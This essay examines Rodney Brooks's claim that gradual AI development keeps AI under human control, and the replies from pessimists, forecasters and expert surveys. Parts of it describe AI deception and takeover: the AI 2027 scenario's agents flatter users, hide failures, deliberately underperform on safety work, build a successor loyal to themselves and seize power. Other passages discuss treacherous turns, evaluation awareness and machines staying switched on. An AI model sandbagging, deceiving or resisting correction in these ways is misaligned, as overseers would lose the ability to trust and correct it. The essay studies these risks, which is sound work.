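# Does gradual development keep AI under control? Rodney Brooks's charge that AI pessimists lack imagination, and the replies

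## What Brooks claimed, and the steps of his argument

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a 2017 essay that gradual development will keep artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. He said people will meet weak and clumsy versions of any dangerous machine long before the dangerous one arrives, and will have learned by then how to handle it. He also charged AI's "pessimists" with a failure of imagination, meaning by that term people who give a substantial probability to AI escaping human control and causing mass harm. Critics of his view think a series of small steps can still end in machines that nobody can stop.

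Brooks joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984, directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003, and then led its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He also founded several robotics companies, including iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

Brooks (2017) published the long version of his essay on his blog at the start of September. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), a shorter adaptation published by MIT Technology Review in October, contains the phrase about AI "getting out of control and killing people". Brooks was arguing against what he called hysteria. A news story had just predicted that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years and cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000. Brooks replied that no robots were then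 doing those jobs. His larger complaint was about seven bad habits of reasoning, such as extending exponential curves too far and treating a future technology as magic without limits.

### The predictions Brooks attacks

In the blog version, Brooks sorts the predictions into four kinds. One is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he describes as autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world. He thinks AGI is possible in principle but very far away. Pessimists mostly worry about superintelligence, an AI system that goes beyond AGI and is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

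Brooks then turns to the Singularity, the idea that AI will one day be better than people at AI research and will take off by itself. Writers on AI safety more often call this an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do the research. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article about experts who think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year, calls it a "runaway loop". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff can be slow or fast, and an intelligence explosion is the usual reason for expecting a fast one. Brooks dismissed the Singularity partly because in 2017 no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That comparison no longer holds, which removes one of his reasons for ruling out a runaway loop but doesn't show that one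 will happen.

His third kind of prediction concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which converts all the matter it can reach into them. Such a machine need not be malicious. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* says the danger is a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving the wrong thing, and calls Hollywood's spontaneously evil robots "just silly". Brooks puts machines that take an active dislike to humans and decide to destroy them in a separate category.

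Misaligned or hostile machines would matter most if they led to loss of control, meaning that humans could no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, on systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions include failures that already occur in current systems, while others cover only very advanced AI. Its own scheme has three bands. "Deviation" causes harm too limited to have national consequences, "bounded" loss of control does severe damage that people could still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control, which the pessimists Brooks has in mind fear, is permanent and as severe as possible.

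### Hollywood scenarios

Brooks calls his sixth error "Hollywood scenarios". In many science-fiction films, the world is just as it is today except for one new thing. He finds that reasonable for aliens, who could arrive without any earlier developments on Earth, and for the *Terminator* films, whose robot comes from the future. The same premise seems silly to him when people develop the technology themselves. In *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man who picks up a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, an example Brooks credits to the writer Tim Harford, a detective uses a pay phone to call a robot almost indistinguishable from a human being. Brooks argues that a society able to build such robots would have changed its newspapers and telephones long before.

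Brooks argues that pessimists write the same kind of script. They imagine a superintelligence appearing in today's world and ask how that world would cope, although the world that eventually builds one will already contain many lesser intelligences and have long experience with them. He illustrates this by working backwards from an evil superintelligence. Before it, he says, there will be machines that are somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent. Before those there will be "really grumpy" machines, before them "quite annoying" ones, and first of all machines that are merely arrogant and unpleasant.

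He repeated the argument a year later in EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an interview with the economist Russ Roberts. He compared the sudden appearance of superintelligence to a man coming in from the yard and telling his wife that he has accidentally built a 747. Building an airliner takes a whole industry, which people would notice.

Brooks told a commenter on his blog that a talk by the writer Sam Harris had partly inspired the essay, and that he had noted six fundamental errors in the talk. In the EconTalk interview he also named the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the astronomer Martin Rees, and said that none of the people who worry about AI had ever worked in the field. A listener, Robert Wiblin, corrected him in the comments with a list of AI researchers who do worry, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook.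 The correction does not affect Brooks's argument about gradual development, but it makes ignorance of the technology a poor explanation for the disagreement.

### Three premises

Brooks doesn't number his steps, but the passage contains three distinct claims about the future:

1. The gradual-arrival premise: superintelligence will come through many intermediate systems, with no sudden jump.
2. The early-warning premise: weaker systems will show the dangerous traits first, in milder and visible form.
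3. The correction premise: people will use that experience to change both the machines and the world around them in time.

In the magazine, Brooks concludes from these that whatever challenges remain "will not be sudden and unexpected". On the blog, he says only that they will not be "as suddenly unexpected as many people think", which allows for some surprise.

Brooks does not describe AI progress as smooth, which complicates his premise that AI will arrive gradually. Under the fifth error he lists, on exponentials, he calls the success of deep learning (the technique behind most modern AI) an isolated event, thirty years in the making, that nobody predicted. He expects that other neglected ideas may at some point produce a rapid jump in the performance of many applications. This is consistent with gradual arrival only if each jump is small compared with the distance from existing AI to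 superintelligence, which Brooks thought enormous. In Martin Ford's interview with him, published by Packt, he remarked that AI had nothing "anywhere near as good as an insect". This defence of the premise weakens as AI improves, because a surprising jump that is harmless from below the level of an insect might not be harmless from somewhere near human level.

The early-warning premise does not follow from gradual arrival. A system's abilities could grow steadily while a dangerous trait stayed hidden or had no effect until the system could act on it. Brooks's sequence of bad-tempered machines makes this problem easy to miss, because a bad temper is easy to notice. The sequence fits the hostile robots of his fourth category much better than the misaligned machines of his third, which have no temper to notice.

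Brooks unintentionally gives a possible example of a mildly misaligned machine. After he buys an airline ticket, he writes, web pages keep showing him advertisements for tickets to the same city. He blames a badly designed evaluation function, the formula by which the program scores its own choices, and sees no sign of great intelligence in it. A pessimist could agree with all of this and still call the program an early, mild case of misalignment, because it pursues a score that doesn't match what anybody wants. The example supports Brooks to the extent that the fault appears early and people notice it. But an advertising program cannot tell who is watching it. For the warnings to continue, the fault has to stay visible in systems that can, and Brooks's gradual progression does not include a machine clever enough to act agreeably while it is still weak.

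Brooks's argument depends mostly on the correction step, which is a prediction about companies, governments and the public more than about machines. In the essay, he says that people will adjust both the new technologies and the environment for them. On EconTalk he was blunter: "We won't let it go that way." His best support is a comparison with horses, made elsewhere in the essay. Horses are autonomous, have desires of their own and are far stronger than their riders, yet humans have lived with them for thousands of years without needing a theorem about them. He is replying to researchers who want mathematical proof that an AI system shares human goals, which he considers a vain hope because large teams cannot prove even a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. The comparison is fair for control learned through practice, but less helpful for superintelligence, since horses have exceeded people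 in strength but never in planning. Brooks still holds the general idea. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects language models to be "boxed in" by surrounding mechanisms, most of which he says have yet to be invented.

### From "not sudden" to "not catastrophic"

Even if Brooks is right on every point so far, his conclusion is about timing and surprise, while the predictions he set out to refute are about the outcome. To refute them, he also needs the premise that people can avert a disaster they see coming, but he never states it.

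Whether the correction premise already covers this depends on how strongly one reads it. It may mean only that people will make adjustments as AI develops. That is very likely true, as it is of almost any technology, but the adjustments could be too small or come too late. If the premise means that the adjustments will be enough, it rules out catastrophe only by assuming the point in dispute. Brooks's one concession, that he is "not saying there may not be challenges", does not settle which reading he intends, because he does not say how large the challenges could be.

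"Sudden" and "unexpected" also mean different things. People can fail to notice a slow change, and they can foresee an event that still happens too fast for them to respond.

Recent writing on loss of control makes it harder to assume that gradual development keeps AI under control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) allows that control could be lost instantly or over years, including through threats and weaknesses that accumulate until something triggers the loss. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses the distinction between active and passive loss. In active loss, AI systems work around human oversight or resist it. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so or because they trust the systems, which can happen without any AI system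 becoming hostile. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats gradual loss as the most likely kind.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose degrees of control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the paper defines control very broadly, as setting and achieving goals, and people have long been losing bits of control in that sense. The paper offers mostly definitions and classifications, which show that the idea of a slow catastrophe is coherent but not that one is likely. Brooks therefore needs an argument against the idea.

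Brooks's unstated step still has considerable merit. When a danger develops slowly, people get many chances to respond that they would not have if it took them by surprise. For a gradual process to end in disaster, people would repeatedly have to miss the signs, or see them and fail to act. Anyone who rejects Brooks's conclusion has to explain why that would happen.

### Brooks's other grounds for calm

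Some of Brooks's reassurance does not depend on gradual development. He holds that the paper-clip machine could never exist "in any version of the real world". He argues that a program would have to understand people very well to subvert human society, and that a program with that understanding would see the trouble it was causing. When a reader challenged this on the blog, Brooks answered that a machine able to trick people out of things they want to keep must know what they want and need. The reader granted that, but replied that knowing it gives the machine no reason to care. I think the reader has the better argument, since a confidence trickster can understand his victim perfectly well and still cheat him. Brooks calls the idea of machines that hate people "even wronger" and spends little time on it.

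He has more evidence for the seventh error on his list, which concerns the speed of deployment. He says new ideas in robotics and AI take "decades, not years" to spread. Factories still use a type of controller introduced in 1968, and one major manufacturer told him that it aims for three software upgrades every twenty years. A driverless van covered 20 kilometres of German motorway in 1987, but thirty years later there was still no large-scale driverless service. An AI system trying to take over the world's factories would therefore have to deal with old wiring and the people who maintain it. In his 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks still maintains that a technology needs decades to reshape an economy. When a commenter suggested that AI might be quicker, he replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake.

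Slow deployment limits how much of the world a misbehaving system could reach. But it could also weaken the rest of Brooks's argument, because people are supposed to learn how to correct AI from experience, which comes largely from using it. If laboratories improve their systems faster than everyone else adopts them, society will be learning from outdated systems.

### What could test the premises

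Brooks says that pessimists "ignore" the changes that would come before superintelligence. Readers can check this part of his argument against the pessimists' books and papers.

Testing the premise that AI will arrive gradually requires measurements of AI performance over time, on tasks that allow a fair comparison between old and new systems. These measurements could reveal a discontinuity, a jump well above the earlier trend, which researchers usually express as the number of years of past progress gained at once. The history of other technologies gives some idea of how common such jumps are. Testing Brooks's argument also requires separate figures on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, because a long series of systems that few people ever use would give society little experience. A takeoff can't be measured in advance, but signs that AI is speeding up AI research would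 be evidence about how long one might last.

Evidence of early warning comes from tests on models and from incidents in use. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans among the abilities that could lead to loss of control. If Brooks is right, weak systems should attempt these things badly and in plain view well before strong ones can do them well. The Institute for Security and Technology's scale of warning levels ends with control mechanisms fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer working. On Brooks's account, warning signs should appear at the lower levels first. A trait that appeared only in the most capable systems would count against him. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because a model may detect that it is being tested, which is called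 evaluation awareness.

The evidence about correction is what developers and governments changed after something went wrong, how long it took, and whether the repair still worked on the next, more capable system. Older technologies offer longer records of the same kind, which are useful to the extent that their failures resemble those of AI. The unstated step is the hardest to test, because no one has lived through a strict loss of control, slow or fast. Judging it depends mostly on theory about how a slow loss would proceed and when, if ever, people would become unable to reverse it.

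## Whether the pessimists overlooked gradual development: their writings and surveys of experts

Pessimists had been arguing about gradual development for almost nine years when Brooks accused them of ignoring it. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated, in a series of blog posts, whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. They called this "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian group where Yudkowsky worked, collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

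### The 2008 debate

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another, so each improvement makes the next one easier. It keeps the best versions to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries at once. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

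Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson thought that no real project had come closer to the UberTool plan. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He put this argument to a leading pessimist a decade before Brooks made much the same point by remarking that nobody builds a 747 by accident in the back yard.

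Hanson listed conditions that decide how far one competitor can pull ahead of the others. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when past wins make the next win easier, and it shrinks when information leaks and competitors share standards. In reply, Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He thought this feedback explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers without making them cleverer, whereas an AI that does AI research would be improving the researcher itself.

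The two men disagreed about where progress would happen as well as how fast. In a local takeoff, one project pulls away from everyone else, while in a global takeoff many companies and countries improve together and trade with one another. Yudkowsky expected a local jump taking weeks or even hours. Brooks's complaint about Hollywood scenarios fits this view fairly well, because the world around the machine has no time to change in so short a jump. But Yudkowsky held the view after hearing an opponent argue well for gradual progress, so Brooks could reasonably call his arguments weak but not say that they "ignore" gradual development.

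### Bostrom's three speeds

Nick Bostrom set out the alternatives more systematically in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that started most of the public argument. He sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He noted that a slow takeoff would give political institutions time to adapt, and that a fast one would be over before people could deliberate. So Brooks's point about the value of time was already in the book he was attacking. Bostrom doubted that people would get that time because he thought a slow takeoff less likely than a moderate or fast one, though he did not rule it out.

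His reasoning rests on a simple formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the optimisation power applied to it (the amount of skilled effort going into improving it) divided by its recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve):

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

While human engineers supply the effort, progress depends on their number and skill. At some point the system may do most of the work of improving itself, and then the effort rises as the system gets smarter. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is even faster if the system also becomes easier to improve, but it can stall if each step gets much harder. The formula clarifies what the disagreement is about but doesn't settle it, because nobody in 2014 could measure recalcitrance.

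Brooks's charge has some force here too. Bostrom devotes much of *Superintelligence* to a single project that gets far enough ahead to dominate the world, and those chapters may leave a reader with little sense of what everyone else was doing. But the book also describes decades in which AI spreads into vehicles, factories and weapons, with accidents and public arguments. This is the setting for what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, when a system that behaved well while it was weak stops doing so. Development in that scenario is gradual, but people draw the wrong lesson from their long experience of it.

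Bostrom also did not think any of this was close. In a 2013 survey of the most cited researchers in the field, the median answers were a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050 that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom thought the experts put too little weight on late dates. If he was right, there would be many decades of weaker machines before the dangerous ones, as Brooks expected.

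### What MIRI and Russell replied to Brooks

Brooks had already tried to reassure readers in late 2014, in a blog post called "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat". MIRI replied in early 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, which also answered the philosopher John Searle. It praised Brooks for dispelling myths about current AI but objected that he had matched Bostrom to "the nearest available 'evil robot panic' stereotype".

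Much of the exchange was about dates. Brooks cited an analysis of 95 predictions, which found that experts were no better than laypeople at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. He concluded that no one knows, and then told his readers to relax, because if we were spectacularly lucky, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years. Kaj Sotala, one of the two researchers behind the analysis, replied that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident that human-level AI is far away either. Sotala's reasoning was correct, and Brooks's forecast looks less plausible now than when he made it.

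MIRI's other main point was that Bostrom's argument does not require malevolence. Brooks had argued that AI would not be a threat because nobody would know how to make it "malevolent". MIRI gave the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost it $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012. The software caused the loss without malice, by efficiently carrying out the wrong instructions.

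Stuart Russell had put this more formally in his own reply to Brooks and others. He wrote that the worry is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Suppose a system controls *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them. The best score will often come from pushing the other *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, because doing so isn't penalized. A delivery program scored only on speed, for instance, would ignore how much fuel it used and how little the driver slept. If people care about one of the neglected variables, the system harms them while doing exactly what they asked.

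Neither reply addresses gradual development, which Brooks had not yet used as an argument. But they make his 2017 essay harder to defend, because it describes a series of bad-tempered machines and leaves out indifferent ones, which his opponents had already told him they were worried about.

Russell took up the later essay in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He agreed with Brooks that a program clever enough to subvert human society could see the trouble it was causing, but denied that this would stop it. In Brooks's own example, the best plan for reaching the goal causes problems for people, so the goal must leave out something they care about. The machine can know that they are suffering, but its objective gives that knowledge no weight. This argument is stronger than the reply Brooks got from a reader on his blog, because Russell shows that the example itself implies a gap between understanding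 harm and caring about it. It assumes that the machine pursues a fixed objective, a design Russell wants engineers to abandon. He would have machines treat human instructions as evidence about what people want, so that a machine would take an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it had made a mistake.

The charge about suddenness also fits Russell poorly. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, he doesn't assume a very fast takeoff, and argues only that AI will become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that this might go badly. He imagines thousands of AI systems in ordinary use, driving cars and choosing what people read. He uses the faults of existing systems to explain the faults of future ones, much as Brooks did with his airline advertisements.

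### Planning for mistakes

The pessimists had also considered how people could correct AI systems. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had asked how people who cannot build a secure webcam could program ethics into a superintelligence with only one chance to get it right. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published in January 2017, eight months before Brooks's essay, replied that this was a good reason not to try. A sensible plan, it argued, should not depend on getting everything right the first time. For example, developers could give AI systems limited tasks and make them "corrigible", meaning that they accept correction from their operators. MIRI wanted machines designed so that people could keep learning to live with them through practice, the process Brooks trusted.

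The same reply also argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People began by fighting rats with clubs and cats, and moved on to traps, poison and birth control. Brooks assumes that humans will learn more than AI from a long acquaintance. That assumption is safe while the machines are weak or cannot learn from the encounters, but becomes doubtful when they can study people as well as people can study them.

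In its 2015 reply to Brooks, MIRI also argued that learning that general AI is 200 years away would be little comfort if safe general AI were 250 years away. The reply quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who observed that researchers usually build a new capability first and that security "often has to catch up". Her remark is also consistent with Brooks's view, since he expects people to catch up, but it doesn't address how much damage happens in the meantime.

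### Pessimists who expect many small steps

By early 2018 Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI safety and then at OpenAI, was arguing for something very close to the gradual-arrival premise. His essay "Takeoff speeds" defines an AI takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build one that is a little worse but still very useful, and people will already be using it to make money and do research.

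Brooks would call Christiano's "slow" takeoff fast. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. A takeoff that passes Christiano's test would still include the fastest economic growth in history, followed by growth several times faster. He expected a run of intermediate systems but didn't think governments and companies would have decades to get used to each one. He also stayed worried about AI after reaching this view, which is awkward for Brooks, because if pessimists had simply overlooked gradual progress, someone who noticed it should have stopped being a pessimist.

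Christiano now expects much less time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports him saying in November that AI progress is on course to become very rapid very soon, that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that developers should pause. This is one researcher's judgement, but he gave the field its standard definition of a slow takeoff.

The most detailed example of a gradual catastrophe is Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The story begins with clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 and follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds a numbered series of systems. Agent-1 flatters its users and, in a few contrived demonstrations, hides evidence that it failed a task. By July 2027 the public has a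 cheap version of Agent-3, hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped, 10% of Americans regard an AI as a close friend, and OpenBrain is deeply unpopular.

In September 2027 OpenBrain catches Agent-4 sabotaging its safety work. The older Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 perform better on some alignment tasks with random noise added to them, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. The company's human researchers circulate a memo about this, which leaks to the New York Times. Congress sends out subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using the system, with some quick repairs that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and that successor gradually becomes the American government's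 trusted adviser. In 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, weaker systems come first and show milder versions of the fault, the public finds out, and institutions respond. The world changes along with the technology, unlike in a film where everything stays the same apart from one new machine. Most of what Brooks predicts therefore happens, but the correction fails, partly because of an arms race and partly because people draw the wrong conclusion from experience. Earlier predictions of AI disasters have not come true, so by late 2027 officials treat anyone still worried as a crank.

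The scenario's second ending supports Brooks more than its reputation suggests. The same committee votes 6–4 the other way, and the company brings in outside researchers, questions isolated copies of Agent-4 until their stories contradict one another, and shuts it down. Only two of the ten members have to change sides to turn catastrophe into survival. So even these pessimists can describe a late correction succeeding, with a good deal of luck. But they are less optimistic about early warning than the plot suggests. In a footnote, they call it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught the sabotage in the first place.

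*AI 2027* departs furthest from Brooks in its timing. It contains plenty of intermediate systems, but these give people time to learn only if they are far enough apart, and the last few arrive within months. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of progress every week. According to the narrators, people probably lose their last plausible chance to keep control only three months after the discovery of the sabotage. The story might well fail Christiano's economic test for a slow takeoff.

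None of this makes the scenario likely. Its co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a concrete story gives people something definite to agree or disagree with and is more compelling than an abstract argument. That is a good reason to write one, but it also calls for caution, because each added detail makes a story less probable as well as more vivid. *AI 2027* is good evidence that pessimists can imagine gradual development, but readers have only the judgement of five people on whether the committee would vote that way.

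### How the dates have moved

The title *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and their medians (the dates by which they saw an even chance of it) were later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. After several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its predicted date for the end of the world, the AI Futures Project published the full history of its forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

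| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both men moved their median dates for AGI earlier again, by about a year and a half, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In August, they moved them slightly earlier still in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

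The latest revision is much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the stage at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR of how much AI is already speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

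A forecast that moves this much in one autumn deserves some suspicion, even though the forecasters publish their mistakes. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had compared the scenario with events and found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Their model then predicted too slow a pace for 2026.

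Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is speeding up but disputes what follows from this. METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research. Getting from an excellent AI researcher to a system that beats experts at almost everything may require data from other fields, which can be gathered only as fast as real-world processes allow. Tadepalli argues that METR's estimate should not change the mind of anyone who already believed in that obstacle. This objection resembles Brooks's own point about factories and old wiring, and it is a better argument against the pessimists than the charge that they overlooked gradual development.

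### What AI researchers say in surveys

A few authors' writings can't show what the wider field believes. The largest survey of the past few years is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 15% of those invited took part, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

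Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely future AI advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the average to about 16%. They asked a different group how likely the same outcome was to result from human inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The two medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome and can't be more likely than all of them together. The answers are better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than of how large it is.

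The survey also asked about an intelligence explosion, which Grace and colleagues described as a feedback loop where AI does nearly all research and, in less than five years, makes technological progress more than ten times faster. More than half of those asked gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly right. They were working AI researchers, so the idea of very rapid progress was not confined to philosophers and people outside the field, contrary to what Brooks had suggested to his EconTalk host. But five years would leave room for many intermediate systems, so the answers don't show that most of them expected a jump overnight.

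*Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Brooks also used the word "tool" in the title of his 2014 post. Of all the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would find the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

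That result does not show that the optimists are the ones with something missing. People who worry about AI read more about AI safety, so the worry may come before the familiarity with its concepts, and an expert can also know an argument and reject it. Field measured familiarity with concepts, and neither his questions nor Grace's tested imagination. Critics also disagree about whether the pessimists have too little imagination or too much. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, suspects them of enjoying their apocalypse a little too much, which would be an excess of imagination. Wennerberg quotes one safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who puts the chance that misaligned AI seriously disrupts ordinary life within a year at "maybe 20%". Wennerberg explicitly declines to judge whether such predictions are true, so this criticism of the pessimists'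 temperament does not depend on whether they are right.

### What forecasters say

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. In its first results, the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, with AI doing years of research in days or weeks and outperforming any human software engineer. The average expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress, with AI as a useful assistant that transforms little, and about a 50% chance of something in between. Expert opinion in 2025 therefore leaned towards the gradual development Brooks expects, but with a substantial chance of progress that would give people much less time to adapt.

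Those answers may already look conservative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies. These results weaken any argument for calm that depends on slow progress. They are much weaker evidence about the danger, because a forecaster can be wrong about how quickly machines improve and still be right that people will keep them under control.

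*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the institute, examined why informed people disagree so much. Its 22 participants, some worried about AI and some not, spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. The worried group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The discussion barely moved either side. The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and one of the best they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

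Both groups had been made to listen to the other side at length, so they can't have disagreed just because one of them had missed an obvious point. Their estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Some of that agreement must come from the broader question. But the sceptics did not think that AI was harmless, and they seem to have been calm about this century largely because they expected the harm to take longer to arrive.

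## The case that building step by step makes AI safe, and the record of other technologies

Much engineering history supports Brooks's third premise, that people will correct AI in time. Most inventors made their machines safe by putting them into use, finding out why they failed and repairing them, rather than by working out every danger in advance. Regulators then turned the repairs into rules for later manufacturers. This iterative correction made boilers, lifts and airliners safe, and its defenders expect it to do the same for AI.

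The stock market provides a small example. By 2010 trading firms had automated much of their buying and selling. On 6 May that year the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points in one afternoon and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Investigators blamed the fall partly on one very large automated sell order, which led other programs to sell too. Regulators brought in circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves too far too fast. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think governments can regulate new uses of AI in the same way.

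The strongest form of the argument doesn't require anyone to foresee what will go wrong. If each AI system is only slightly more capable than the one before, its failures should be only slightly worse, and the people repairing it will have recent experience from repairing its predecessor. AI developers also have tools that crash investigators lack. They can copy a system exactly, run the same situation a thousand times, look inside the model for the causes of a failure and send a repair to every user overnight. On this view, asking for proof today that a superintelligence will be safe is premature, as it would have been to ask the Wright brothers to prove that a jumbo jet would be safe.

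### Pinker and ordinary engineering

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the most general version of the argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Once people put aside their fantasies about AI, he wrote, it is like any other technology: "developed incrementally, designed to satisfy multiple conditions, tested before it is implemented". The second point is his reply to the thought experiment about a machine that makes paper clips at the expense of everything else. Engineers design cars to be safe as well as fast, so he sees no reason to expect a powerful machine with a single goal.

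Pinker supported this with Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down", because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. Russell is one of the pessimists, and he was telling AI researchers what their field ought to become. His remark is accurate about bridge-building, but it is poor evidence that AI companies already work that way.

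In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He argues in the letter that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. If he is right, no machine could achieve mastery overnight by thinking alone. It would need many trials in the real world, where people could see them and step in.

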